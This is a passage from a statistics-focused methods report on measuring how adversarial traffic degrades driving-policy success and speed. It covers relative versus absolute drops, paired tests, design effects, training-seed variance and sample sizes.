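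The failure ratio also has a ceiling. A policy that fails every episode under attack has a ratio of 1/(1 − S₀), which is 2.1 for the IDM-trained policy at the bottleneck and 11.4 for the SocialComm-trained one. Although the two policies have similar ratios, the IDM-trained policy's ratio rose 60% of the way from 1 (no change) to its ceiling, while the SocialComm-trained policy's rose less than 7% of the way. These percentages equal the relative drops.

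The change in log-odds has no limit in either direction, but it is very sensitive to small changes in the success rate near 0 or 100%. A fall from 2.4 to 1.2% is only 24 episodes in 2,000, yet it changes the log-odds by 0.71, more than the fall from 91.2 to 85.2% does. The log-odds are undefined at 0 and 100%, and the failure ratio is also undefined for a policy with a perfect baseline.

### A large drop can belong to the better policy

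At the bottleneck, the SocialComm-trained policy lost far more to SocialCommAdv than the other three policies did, and its loss was the largest by all four measures. Its higher baseline does not fully explain the difference. It lost 6.6% of its baseline successes, while no other policy lost more than 2.5%. Its failures rose by 68%, while the others' rose by less than 7%.

It was still the best policy in that traffic. It completed 85.2% of its episodes under attack, ten points more than any other policy completed there without an attack. A developer who chose the policy with the smallest drop would have picked the IDM-trained one, which completed 50.8%.

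Under FailMaker the order reverses, with a success rate of 20.6% for the IDM-trained policy and 2.4% for the SocialComm-trained one. The better choice then depends on how often a vehicle would meet such traffic. The SocialComm-trained policy is 39.2 points ahead in the baseline flow and 18.2 behind in FailMaker, so the IDM-trained policy would complete more trips overall only if more than 39.2 / (39.2 + 18.2), or about 68%, of them were in hostile traffic. This calculation requires the success rates themselves, not just the two drops.

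### Corrections from image recognition

Researchers who test image classifiers on distorted or unfamiliar pictures have long had to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and pixelation, at five severities to a standard set of photographs. Their relative corruption error compares the errors that a corruption adds for one model with the errors it adds for AlexNet, an early neural network that serves as a fixed yardstick:

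relative corruption error = (sum of the model's added errors over the five severities) / (the same sum for AlexNet).

ResNet-50, a later network, misclassified 23.9% of the clean photographs, against 43.5% for AlexNet. On corrupted photographs its errors averaged 76.7% of AlexNet's. But its relative corruption error averaged 105.0%, which means that corruption raised its error rate slightly more than AlexNet's, on average. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that the later network improved mostly in accuracy and hardly at all in resistance to corruption.

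Dividing a model's loss by a reference model's loss adjusts for the difficulty of each corruption, but a model still can't lose more points than it started with. With the IDM-trained policy as the reference, the SocialComm-trained policy would score 88.8 / 31.4, or 283%, at the FailMaker bottleneck. The IDM-trained policy started at 52, so it could not have lost 88.8 points.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, used a different correction. They give the example of one model that falls from 80 to 75% accuracy and another that falls from 90 to 76%. The second is ahead on both tests, but they call the first more robust. To make that idea precise, they ran 204 models and fitted a line through the ordinary ones, which predicts a model's accuracy on the harder test from its accuracy on the standard one:

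predicted log-odds of S₁ = w × (log-odds of S₀) + b,

where w and b come from the fit. A model's effective robustness is its actual S₁ minus the predicted one. A positive value means that the model did better than its baseline would lead one to expect.

Taori and colleagues warn against relying on effective robustness alone, because a model can gain it while getting worse at both tests. On one test made from video frames, models trained to resist adversarial images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the same network without the special training. Accuracy also hit a floor on a set of photographs that other researchers had selected because a ResNet-50 got them wrong. All the models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on that set, whatever their ordinary accuracy.

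Four policies are too few to fit such a line for driving, and the line might not slope the way it does for images. Image models that are more accurate on the original test usually do better on the harder test too. At the FailMaker bottleneck, however, policies with higher baseline success did worse under attack. The policies with baselines of 52.0, 71.6, 75.2 and 91.2% had success rates under attack of 20.6, 6.5, 4.6 and 2.4%, respectively.

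A later objection applies directly to the 2023 study. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared models trained on two different image collections. Whichever collection the baseline test came from, the models trained on the other looked more robust. A model does worse on a baseline test that doesn't match its training, which lowers its expected score on the harder test. They propose predicting S₁ from the scores on both baseline tests. In one comparison, this reduced an apparent advantage of 3.9 points to 0.6.

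Zhang and colleagues found that policies do best in the traffic they trained in. The SocialComm-trained policy had this advantage in the baseline, which could have made its drops larger relative to those of the other policies. Measuring baselines in several normal traffic flows would show the size of this effect.

Dividing by the baseline also does not guarantee a fair comparison. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of object detectors, subtracts the relative drop from 1 and describes the resulting score as independent of absolute performance, yet finds that the score rises with accuracy. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that larger image models lost less accuracy than smaller ones, but that their higher baseline accuracy explained the difference. *CHAOS* (2025), a benchmark for models that read charts, combines the relative loss and the remaining error in a single score. Such a score is convenient for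 ranking, but readers cannot recover either success rate from it.

### What to print

Words such as "drop" are ambiguous without units. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) defines an accuracy drop as either an absolute or a percentage difference, so a "20% drop" from 80% could leave 60% or 64%. "Relative robustness" is also ambiguous, since *Robust Onion* uses it for the share of accuracy that a model keeps, while Taori and colleagues use it for the difference in points between two versions of a model on the harder test.

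Guidelines for medical trials recommend reporting both an absolute and a relative effect. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data* found that only 8% of the trials it reviewed reported both with confidence intervals. It argues that the event rates in each group, together with either kind of effect, can describe the result fully. For a driving test, that means reporting both success rates and the drop in percentage points, from which a reader can calculate the other three measures.

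The number of episodes in each flow should appear beside its success rate. In the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) similarly ask researchers to report the number of participants analysed in each trial group. A failure ratio of 2 could mean that failures rose from 1 to 2 in 100 episodes, which could easily be luck, or from 100 to 200 in 10,000. For the mild attack at the bottleneck, a complete entry would read: "Success fell from 91.2% (1,824 of 2,000 episodes) to 85.2% (1,704 of 2,000), a drop of 6.0 percentage points."

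## What does a loss of speed add to a loss of success?

Average speed shows delays that a success rate misses. It is harder to interpret, though, because it also depends on how episodes end and on how fast the policy drives when nobody is attacking it.

### How episodes turn into an average speed

Zhang and colleagues average the ego's speed within each episode and then across episodes. If episode k lasts T time steps and there are N episodes, then

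speed of episode k = (sum of the ego's speeds at its T steps) / T

mean speed = (sum of the N episode speeds) / N.

Each episode counts equally toward the average speed, however long it lasts. A crash ends the episode, so the average leaves out the time the wrecked car would have spent standing still.

Suppose a route is 100 metres long, the time limit is 40 seconds, and in normal traffic the ego completes all 100 episodes at a steady 10 m/s. Three adversaries then attack it:

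| Adversary | Success | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10 m/s |
| Rams the ego halfway along the route in 50 episodes | 50% | 10 m/s |
| Drives slowly ahead of the ego, so that every trip takes 20 seconds | 100% | 5 m/s |
| Stops in front of the ego after 20 metres in 50 episodes | 50% | 5.25 m/s |

Ramming halves the success rate but leaves the mean speed unchanged, because the ego was doing 10 m/s until impact. The slow leader halves the mean speed without reducing the success rate. The car that stops also halves the success rate, but it lowers the mean speed too, because the ego covers only 20 metres in 40 seconds, or 0.5 m/s, in each blocked episode.

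The mean speed also depends on how it is calculated. Dividing total distance by total time gives long episodes more weight, and the mean speed behind the stopped car becomes 6,000 metres / 2,500 seconds, or 2.4 m/s. If the tester counts a rammed car as stationary until the time limit, the mean speed under ramming falls from 10 to about 5.6 m/s. Mean speeds from different studies are hard to compare unless each study states which method it used.

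A crash can even raise the average speed. An ego that approaches a roundabout at 10 m/s for six seconds and then circulates safely at 5 m/s for another six averages 7.5 m/s, but it would average 10 m/s if it crashed on entry. In a layout where cars start from rest, an early crash would lower the average, because only the slow first seconds would be counted.

### Speeds in the 2023 study

Zhang and colleagues report speed as a percentage but do not say of what. The most likely base is the vehicle's maximum speed, because their training reward uses that ratio:

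speed reward = 2 × (speed / maximum speed) − 1.

If the speeds are percentages of the maximum speed, a drop of 10 points is a tenth of that maximum and a larger share of the ego's normal speed. They cannot be percentages of the policy's own speed in normal traffic, because the baseline figures would then all be 100. A negative drop in this table is a gain.

| Layout | Policy trained in | SocialComm | SocialCommAdv | Drop | FailMaker | Drop |
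|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | IDM | 47.4 | 46.4 | 1.0 | 37.3 | 10.1 |
| | MACAD | 49.8 | 49.7 | 0.1 | 36.1 | 13.7 |
| | CoPO | 49.3 | 47.6 | 1.7 | 34.9 | 14.4 |
| | SocialComm | 52.1 | 51.0 | 1.1 | 36.5 | 15.6 |
| Bottleneck | IDM | 58.6 | 57.5 | 1.1 | 34.5 | 24.1 |
| | MACAD | 74.3 | 73.9 | 0.4 | 24.3 | 50.0 |
| | CoPO | 71.4 | 70.0 | 1.4 | 27.7 | 43.7 |
| | SocialComm | 81.5 | 78.5 | 3.0 | 24.3 | 57.2 |
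| Merge | IDM | 51.6 | 51.2 | 0.4 | 15.1 | 36.5 |
| | MACAD | 54.7 | 54.2 | 0.5 | 17.6 | 37.1 |
| | CoPO | 55.6 | 53.5 | 2.1 | 19.4 | 36.2 |
| | SocialComm | 60.9 | 59.4 | 1.5 | 16.8 | 44.1 |
| Roundabout | IDM | 38.3 | 38.3 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 18.1 |
| | MACAD | 39.4 | 39.6 | −0.2 | 25.1 | 14.3 |
| | CoPO | 42.9 | 42.3 | 0.6 | 22.9 | 20.0 |
| | SocialComm | 43.4 | 42.5 | 0.9 | 19.9 | 23.5 |

Zhang and colleagues write that speed fell for every policy on every layout, but their figures include two exceptions. At the roundabout in SocialCommAdv traffic, the IDM-trained policy kept its speed and the MACAD-trained policy's speed rose by 0.2 points, though each lost about two points of success.

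The gain could easily be chance. If the ego's average speed per episode had a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two means, each over 2,000 independent episodes, would have a standard error of about 0.3 points. The gain could also arise because crashes shorten episodes. If two more episodes per 100 failed, and the average speed in each was 10 points higher than it would have been over a completed trip, the mean would rise by 0.2 points.

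Only two of the 16 drops in SocialCommAdv traffic exceed 2 points. The largest is 3.0 points, for the SocialComm-trained policy at the bottleneck, which also lost the most success under that attack.

Averaging over the four policies makes it easier to compare speed with success:

| Layout | Baseline speed | Speed drop in SocialCommAdv | Speed drop in FailMaker | Share of speed lost in FailMaker | Share of success lost in FailMaker |
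|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 49.7 | 1.0 | 13.5 | 27% | 36% |
| Bottleneck | 71.5 | 1.5 | 43.8 | 61% | 88% |
| Merge | 55.7 | 1.1 | 38.5 | 69% | 87% |
| Roundabout | 41.0 | 0.3 | 19.0 | 46% | 73% |

At the roundabout, policies lost nearly as much success as in the merge, but only half as many points of speed. Much of this difference arises because cars were already slow at the roundabout and could lose at most 41 points. They lost 46% of their normal speed, well above the share lost at the intersection. Even by this measure, the roundabout had the lowest ratio of speed loss to success loss, but the bottleneck's ratio was not much higher.

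### Fast crashes cannot explain most of the failures

The success rates left open whether FailMaker traffic hits the ego or holds it up. The speeds narrow this down. At the bottleneck, the SocialComm-trained policy failed in 97.6% of its FailMaker episodes, and its mean speed was 24.3. Even if it had stood still throughout its few successes, its failed episodes could have averaged no more than

24.3 / 0.976 ≈ 24.9,

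which is less than a third of its normal 81.5. The same calculation over all four policies gives a ceiling of 19.0 for failed episodes in the merge, against a normal speed of 55.7, and of 28.2 at the roundabout, against 41.0. At the intersection, so many episodes succeeded that the ceiling is too high to be informative.

So in most of these failures, either the traffic slowed the ego before it failed, or a collision came so early that the ego was still picking up speed. Neither case resembles the ramming in the invented example. The attackers' training would encourage them to slow the ego, because its speed reward turns negative below half the maximum speed and a hostile vehicle gains from each additional moment the ego spends below that threshold. But a general traffic jam would produce low speeds too.

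Speed adds less to a ranking of the four policies. At the bottleneck and the roundabout, the policies that completed more FailMaker episodes also drove faster in them, apart from one tie, so a developer choosing a policy for either layout would learn little from the FailMaker speeds beyond what the success rates show.

### A cautious policy has less speed to lose

Drops in speed also depend on how boldly a policy normally drives. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of driver in four ways and tested each version on 70 recorded traffic scenarios, first unaltered and then with an adversarial vehicle. One version trained only on replayed traffic. The other three also faced attacks during training, generated by SAGE (the study's own method), an older method called CAT, or a simple rule that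 bends another car's path into the ego's.

CAT takes candidate paths from a model of real traffic and picks the one most likely to hit the ego. Zhang et al., in *CAT*, a separate work from the four-layout study, report that training against it makes driving safer in both replayed and adversarial traffic. The figures from Nie and colleagues agree on collisions but show what else changed. Each cell gives the result in normal traffic and then under SAGE's strongest attack:

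| Trained with | Average speed | Collision rate | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay only | 9.03 to 8.77 | 0.23 to 0.44 | 0.72 to 0.62 |
| CAT | 7.21 to 6.85 | 0.18 to 0.37 | 0.67 to 0.58 |
| Rule-based attack | 6.00 to 5.99 | 0.13 to 0.33 | 0.63 to 0.50 |
| SAGE | 9.27 to 8.98 | 0.16 to 0.31 | 0.77 to 0.69 |

Nie and colleagues give no unit for speed, but it is probably metres per second, since their accelerations are in m/s² and 9 km/h would be a jogging pace. In normal traffic, the CAT-trained policy drove 20% slower than the policy trained on replay. It also covered less of the route and crashed less often, with a collision rate of 0.18 against 0.23. The speed gap is far larger than the spread they report for either policy, while the collision gap is about the size of the CAT-trained policy's spread (0.05). Some or all of the safety gain may therefore come from slower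 driving, which gives more time to react.

A drop in speed can be a misleading measure of robustness. The policy trained on the rule-based attack lost more of its route completion than any of the other three, and its collision rate rose from 0.13 to 0.33. Yet its speed fell by only 0.01 from 6.00, the smallest drop of the four, because it was already so slow that an attack could reduce its speed very little.

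However, a policy can crash less without driving more cautiously. The SAGE-trained policy was the fastest in normal traffic and completed the largest share of its routes, yet it crashed less than the policy trained on replay. It had an advantage in the adversarial test, which used the attack it had trained against, but it also completed the largest share of its routes under the CAT and rule-based attacks. *From Attacks to Curricula* likewise reports fewer crashes and more of the route completed after adversarial training, although its core metrics include how fast training converges but not how fast the policy drives.

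*CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test of caution than comparing separately trained policies, which cannot isolate it because their training may have changed other habits too. Its network takes preferences about matters such as safety, comfort and target speed as an input, so the same network can drive in a normal or aggressive style. Wei, Wu and colleagues ran it on 1,000 recorded scenarios with a lot of interaction, each in eight kinds of traffic. A run scores zero if the network misses its goal, causes a collision or leaves the road. Otherwise, the score reflects comfort and lane-keeping.

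Switching from the normal to the aggressive style raised the network's score from 58.5 to 69.9 and the ego's at-fault collision rate from 3.75% to 4.38%. A setting halfway between the two gave intermediate results on both measures. A tester who mistook the two styles for different policies would conclude that one was safer, although the same network produced both without further training.

Wei and colleagues then trained the network further by going back to a point before a failure, retrying the task in several styles and teaching the network to imitate the retries that worked. In the normal style, the retrained network scored 66.6 and caused collisions in 2.57% of runs, a lower rate than the original network had in any of the three styles. A change of style could improve either completion or collisions alone, so an improvement in both is better evidence of skill.

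### More informative ways to report speed

Separate rates for crashes and time-outs would resolve much of the ambiguity. Wei and colleagues give such a breakdown for the original network on the same 1,000 scenarios:

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Completed | 68.4% |
| Ran out of time | 23.1% |
| Collision, ego at fault | 3.8% |
| Collision, ego not at fault | 4.5% |
| Left the road | 0.2% |

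Nearly three quarters of the failures were time-outs, so this network's main problem is hesitation. That would not be clear from the success rate alone, and the network would look capable if judged only by its collision rates. The breakdown also shows that the extra training turned 45.9% of the timed-out runs into completed ones, while the same amount of ordinary further training fixed only 4.9%.

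Time to finish measures delay more directly than speed does, but failed runs have no finishing time. Dropping them would make a policy that fails on all the slow trips look faster than it is. Wei and colleagues treat the arrival time of an uncompleted task as infinite when they rank retries. A single infinite time makes the mean infinite, but the median stays finite as long as more than half of the runs finish. The tester can also plot the share of episodes finished by each moment, a curve that ends at the success rate. In the invented example with the slow leader, no trips are finished at 15 seconds and all are finished at 20. The ramming car and the stopped car both give a curve that reaches 50% at 10 seconds and stays there, so the tester still needs to report the crash and time-out rates with the plot.

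Another option is to compare speeds only over the cases that succeed in both flows. This removes the distortions from crashes and time-outs, so any remaining drop in speed is a real delay on completed trips. But it also leaves out the cases in which the attack did the most harm, so the measured delay will usually be smaller than the delay the attack causes.

The selection can also make the better policy look worse. Suppose two policies both drive at 10 m/s in normal traffic and complete all of 100 cases. In 60 cases, the attacker hardly interferes, and both policies slow to 9 m/s. In the other 40, it blocks the road. One policy waits behind it until time runs out, while the other finds a way past and finishes at 4 m/s. Over the cases that each policy completes in both flows, the policy that gets stuck loses 1 m/s, and the one that always arrives loses

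(60 × 1 + 40 × 6) / 100 = 3 m/s.

If the comparison included only cases that both policies complete in both flows, each policy would show a loss of 1 m/s. This is fair to both policies but covers only the easy cases, so the number of cases matters as much as the speed loss. For the SocialComm-trained policy at the FailMaker bottleneck, such a comparison would use at most 48 of 2,000 episodes.

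## How should normal and adversarial runs be paired, and how many are enough?

Under SocialCommAdv, the milder attack in the 2023 study, the sixteen drops in success rate ranged from 1.0 to 6.0 percentage points. Every policy drove the same 200 cases in each flow, so comparing results case by case can detect smaller drops than treating the runs as unrelated samples of 2,000 episodes each. With that treatment, only five of the sixteen drops would clearly exceed what chance could produce. But each case was repeated ten times, so 2,000 episodes provide less evidence than 2,000 different cases would.

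### A paired test step by step

The tester first writes a list of cases, each with its map, routes, starting positions and driver types, and keeps that list for the whole study. Only the map, routes and starting positions can match exactly from one traffic flow to another, because the drivers differ. Their SVOs, for example, come from different ranges in SocialComm and FailMaker.

If the test list changes between runs, that change can itself affect the results. *DriveDNA* (2026), a benchmark for recognising drivers by their style, at first used one random seed both to train a model and to choose its test drives. A seed determines the sequence a random-number generator produces, so changing the seed could also change the test drives. One model showed a gain of 1.16 nats, a unit of information. With the test drives fixed and the training repeated with the same seed, the gain was 0.07 nats.

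Next, the tester runs the frozen policy on every case in the baseline flow and again, with the same seed, in the adversarial flow. Each pair of runs falls into one of four cells:

| | Success in adversarial flow | Failure in adversarial flow |
|---|---|---|
| **Success in baseline flow** | a | b |
| **Failure in baseline flow** | c | d |

With n pairs in total,

drop = (b − c) / n

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

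95% interval = drop ± 1.96 × standard error.

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. The pairs in b and c are discordant, meaning the policy succeeds in one flow and fails in the other. Only these pairs contribute to the drop. For a given drop, having fewer of them makes the interval narrower.

This is a special case of a general rule. If X is the baseline result and Y the adversarial result on the same case, then

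Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

When some cases are hard in both flows and others are easy in both, X and Y have positive covariance, and subtracting within cases removes the variation they share. The covariance can also be negative, for instance if an attack works best on the cases that are easiest in normal traffic. Pairing then widens the interval.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, uses the same two counts. If the attack made no difference, discordant pairs would be as likely to fall in b as in c. The statistic

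(b − c)² / (b + c)

would then exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. With fewer than about 25 discordant pairs, an exact calculation, like the one for a run of coin tosses, is safer.

### What 1.7 points could mean

At the intersection, the success rate of the IDM-trained policy tested by Zhang and colleagues fell from 76.5% (1,530 successes) to 74.8% (1,496) under attack. Treating the two sets of runs as independent samples gives a drop of 1.7 points with a 95% interval from −1.0 to 4.4, so the attack may have had no effect.

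A paired analysis needs to know how many pairs were discordant. The two success rates fix b − c at 34 but say nothing about b + c. Here are two possibilities:

| Discordant pairs | Success in both | Baseline only | Adversarial only | Neither | 95% interval (points) | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,413 | 117 | 83 | 387 | 0.3 to 3.1 | 5.8 (p = 0.02) |
| 600 | 1,213 | 317 | 283 | 187 | −0.7 to 4.1 | 1.9 (p = 0.17) |

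The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from an even split if the attack had no effect. The loss is probably real with 200 discordant pairs but could easily be chance with 600, and the dividing line is at about 300.

If the outcomes in the two flows were independent, we would expect about 737 discordant pairs, so 600 means that pairing helped very little. With 200, the correlation between the two outcomes is about 0.73. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, calculates the equivalent number of unpaired runs by dividing the number of paired runs by one minus the correlation. By that rule, the 4,000 paired episodes would be as informative as about 14,800 unpaired ones.

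Sharma's example compares a simulated economy with and without a basic income, using 22 matched seeds. The estimated change in the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, was −0.039, with a paired interval of −0.052 to −0.027. Analyzing the same 44 runs without the matching widened the interval to −0.097 to 0.018. Correlations between matched runs were mostly above 0.9, which is higher than one should expect when an attack changes how every other car drives.

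The 2023 tables include neither intervals nor discordant counts, so readers cannot tell which row of the table above is closer to the truth. All sixteen SocialCommAdv drops are positive, which is some evidence that the losses are real. If the drops were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, all sixteen would be positive with a probability of 1 in 65,536. That figure overstates the evidence because the policies shared cases and attackers, but the pattern is still hard to explain by luck alone. Chance is hardly a concern for the FailMaker losses. The SocialComm-trained policy lost 88.8 points at the bottleneck, with an interval of about ±1.4 points even without pairing.

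### Why matched runs drift apart

A normal run and an adversarial run with the same case and seed start out identical, then diverge. When the attacker pulls out where an ordinary driver would have waited, the ego brakes, the car behind it brakes, and a few seconds later most nearby cars are in different positions than in the normal run. This divergence is part of the attack's effect, so a tester should not try to remove it.

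Paired runs can also diverge for a reason unrelated to the attack. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in simulated epidemics. Most such programs draw all their random numbers from a single stream, so once one run uses a number that the other does not, every later number can go to a different purpose. In a traffic simulation, each background driver might draw a number at every step to vary its braking slightly. If an attacker crashes and the simulator removes it, the next car to draw receives the number meant for the attacker, and cars on the far side of the junction begin to drive differently although nothing in the traffic around them has changed.

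Klein and colleagues address this by giving each kind of decision its own stream of random numbers. They reset each stream at every time step to a position that depends only on the seed and the step, and assign each individual a fixed place in the list of numbers. In some of their applications, this cut the number of simulations needed for a given precision more than tenfold. The reduction would probably be smaller in traffic, because cars respond to each other many times a second and the real effects of an attack spread quickly.

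Some simulators give different results when the same test is repeated. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation in CARLA between repeated tests with the same starting conditions and events. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which a third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially flaky, meaning that the result could change even if the test did not. The causes included bugs and the rendering engine.

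The policy can also be a source of randomness. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares three runs of the same hard-braking route under two drivers. A rule-based driver repeated its speed profile exactly, while the speeds of a driver trained by reinforcement learning varied between runs with an average standard deviation of 3.02 m/s. Because the rule-based driver's runs were identical, the learned driver is the more likely source of the variation. Many learned policies choose actions partly at random, and a tester can usually switch that off.

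Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, found two further problems with MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates its own roads. It can redraw the traffic at every reset regardless of the scenario's seed, so two runs of the same scenario may share a map but contain different cars. A simulator left running between episodes also carried over some state, so each episode depended on earlier ones. They held the traffic fixed and started a fresh simulator for every episode. When they then repeated five episodes, each gave the same reward, collision cost and length as before.

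*Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013) repeats the textbook answer that one can find out how much matched seeds help only by running the simulation again without them. If a test has several seeds per case, the tester can check without new runs whether matching seeds helps beyond matching cases. The tester can pair seed 1 in the baseline flow with seed 2 in the adversarial flow of the same case, and so on, and count the discordant pairs again. If the count hardly rises, matching the seeds was contributing almost nothing.

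### Ten runs of one case are not ten cases

The standard error above assumes that the pairs are independent, but the 2023 study used ten pairs per case. A case that starts the ego behind a slow queue is likely to be difficult every time, so its tenth pair adds much less information than a pair from a new case would.

The usual correction is the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of runs per case and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same case. Dividing the number of episodes by the design effect gives the number of independent episodes that would be equally informative. If ρ is 0 the ten runs are as good as ten cases, and if ρ is 1 they are worth one. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3 the design effect is 3.7, and 2,000 episodes are worth about 540.

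Zhang and colleagues do not report ρ, but 0.3 is plausible. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the same problem in tests of language models. One of these tests, MGSM, has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Grouping the ten versions of each question made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.28. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error tripled. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model tests are 40 to 60% too small. Ignoring a design effect of 3.7 would make them 48% too small.

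Adding more seeds per case soon brings little benefit. With 200 cases and ρ = 0.3, going from 10 seeds per case to 20 raises the effective number of episodes from 540 to about 600, and the limit is 667 however many seeds are added. Using 400 cases with 10 seeds each takes the same number of runs as 200 cases with 20 seeds, but gives about 1,080 effective episodes. Repeats are still useful when new cases are hard to build, or when the tester wants to know which cases are reliably dangerous.

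For a drop, the relevant ρ is the correlation between the *differences* within a case. It may be smaller than the correlation between the success rates, because a case that is hard in both flows produces differences near zero. It will be large if the attack reliably causes failures in some cases and not in others. If ρ is 0.3 and there are 200 discordant pairs, the interval of 0.3 to 3.1 points widens to −1.0 to 4.4, the same interval we had before pairing.

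A tester with the individual results does not need to guess ρ. It is enough to average the ten differences for each case and treat the averages as the data:

standard error of the drop = (standard deviation of the 200 case averages) / √200.

This works for speed as well as success. Miller gives an equivalent formula for groups of unequal size. McNemar's test should not be applied to all 2,000 pairs at once, because it assumes the pairs are independent, and repeats are not.

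The significance tests in the 2023 study have this weakness. Zhang and colleagues used paired t-tests elsewhere in the paper, including one set that compares policies over four ordinary flows, but they counted every episode as a sample. Each comparison in that set has 8,000 samples per policy, from 200 cases that each appear 40 times. With ρ = 0.3, these would be equivalent to about 630 independent samples. Fifteen of the sixteen tests gave p-values below 0.0001. After such a correction, a result just below that threshold would have a p-value of nearly 0.3, while a much stronger one would still be significant. The published threshold doesn't show which of the fifteen results would remain significant.

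### Would the same training give the same result again?

Running more cases improves the estimate of how much one policy's performance drops, but it doesn't show whether another policy trained the same way from a different seed would lose as much. To support a claim that a *training method* produces robust policies, researchers need to train several policies from different seeds.

Tetteh and Fleming show how large this second kind of variation can be. They tested whether CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description, could make driving policies safer. During training, their method adds a bonus when the scene matches phrases such as "the car is staying centered in its lane", while the method they compare it with, PPO-Lagrangian, has no such bonus. Both methods penalise a policy when its collision cost exceeds a budget, and an episode counts as a catastrophe if its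 cost is more than four times that budget. The study compares two training methods in ordinary traffic, but comparing two traffic flows raises the same statistical problem.

In the hardest MetaDrive setting, which had the densest traffic and the largest maps, each method produced ten policies, and each policy was tested on 50 episodes. The catastrophe rate was 31.6% without the bonus and 19.4% with it, a difference of 12.2 percentage points.

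A mistake then gave them a replication. They had trained a second set of policies to test a recalibrated version of the bonus, but the recalibration was never switched on in MetaDrive. The second set therefore had the same configuration as the first:

| Setting | First set (policies) | Second set (policies) | Difference in catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32.7% (3) | 25.2% (5) | 7.5 points |
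| Medium | 28.0% (5) | 21.2% (5) | 6.8 points |
| Hard | 19.4% (10) | 27.6% (5) | 8.2 points |

On the four training seeds shared by the two Hard sets, the gap was 11.5 points, almost as large as the improvement the study was meant to measure. Individual policies trained for the Hard setting had catastrophe rates from 0 to 48%.

An ordinary test that counts episodes would have found a statistically significant difference between the two Hard sets (p ≈ 0.01), even though the sets did not differ in method. Tetteh and Fleming instead shuffled whole policies between the sets and calculated how often a gap this large would appear, which gave p = 0.29.

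To calculate each interval, they drew policies at random, with replacement, from each group, recalculated the difference, and repeated this 10,000 times. For the Hard setting, the middle 95% of the results ranged from a reduction of 3.2 points to a reduction of 21.8. Treating the 500 episodes per method as independent would have given an interval of about 6.9 to 17.5, little more than half as wide. They conclude that the direction of the improvement is detectable but its size is uncertain, which seems right.

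Even the direction needs careful interpretation, because some policies looked safer partly by doing little. With the bonus, 28.6% of Hard episodes had no collision cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% without it, and most of these came from two training runs. On a walled race track, another environment, no policy completed any of the seven stages, and average cost rose almost in step with distance travelled. A policy that does little could pass through adversarial traffic with hardly any added collisions. Its low success rate in the baseline flow would reveal this, if the tester reports it.

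Training noise is not always so large. In *CLOVER* (2026), scores from three training seeds differ by less than 0.02 points on the first version of NAVSIM, which has over 12,000 scenes, deterministic scoring and no reactive traffic. Small differences between policies have little chance to grow under those conditions. It is therefore sensible to measure the noise in the test being used.

The 2023 study cannot be used to estimate how much results vary between training runs, because it has only one trained policy per type of traffic. Its ten seeds per case vary only the test. The MACAD-trained policy's average loss to FailMaker was 2.2 points smaller than the CoPO-trained policy's, and a second round of training might well reverse that order. The adversarial flows are also trained, so retraining FailMaker from a new seed could make it somewhat stronger or weaker.

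### How many are enough?

The number of cases depends mostly on the size of the drop. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop δ at the usual 5% level, a tester needs roughly

n = 7.85 × (D − δ²) / δ²

independent pairs, where D is the share of pairs that are discordant and both quantities are fractions. For a policy that starts at 76.5%:

| True drop | Pairs needed if 10% are discordant | Pairs needed if 30% are discordant | Episodes needed per flow without pairing |
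|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 points | 2,700 | 8,100 | 10,000 |
| 3 points | 860 | 2,600 | 3,300 |
| 5 points | 310 | 930 | 1,200 |

These numbers refer to different cases, so if each case runs several times, the tester should multiply the number of pairs by the design effect. By this standard, 200 cases are too few to detect most of the SocialCommAdv losses, however many seeds are used. A few dozen cases would be enough to detect a loss of 30 points, which is typical of FailMaker at the intersection.

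Fewer training runs are needed, but they are harder to carry out. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026), a study of driving in unfamiliar simulated towns, treats each training seed as one independent observation, however many episodes the resulting policy drives. Its intervals use Student's t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty of estimating a spread from a few values. Suppose the results of policies trained the same way with different seeds have a standard deviation of 10 points, close to what Tetteh and Fleming found in the Hard setting. The 95% interval for their average is about ±25 points with three policies, ±12 with five and ±7 with ten.

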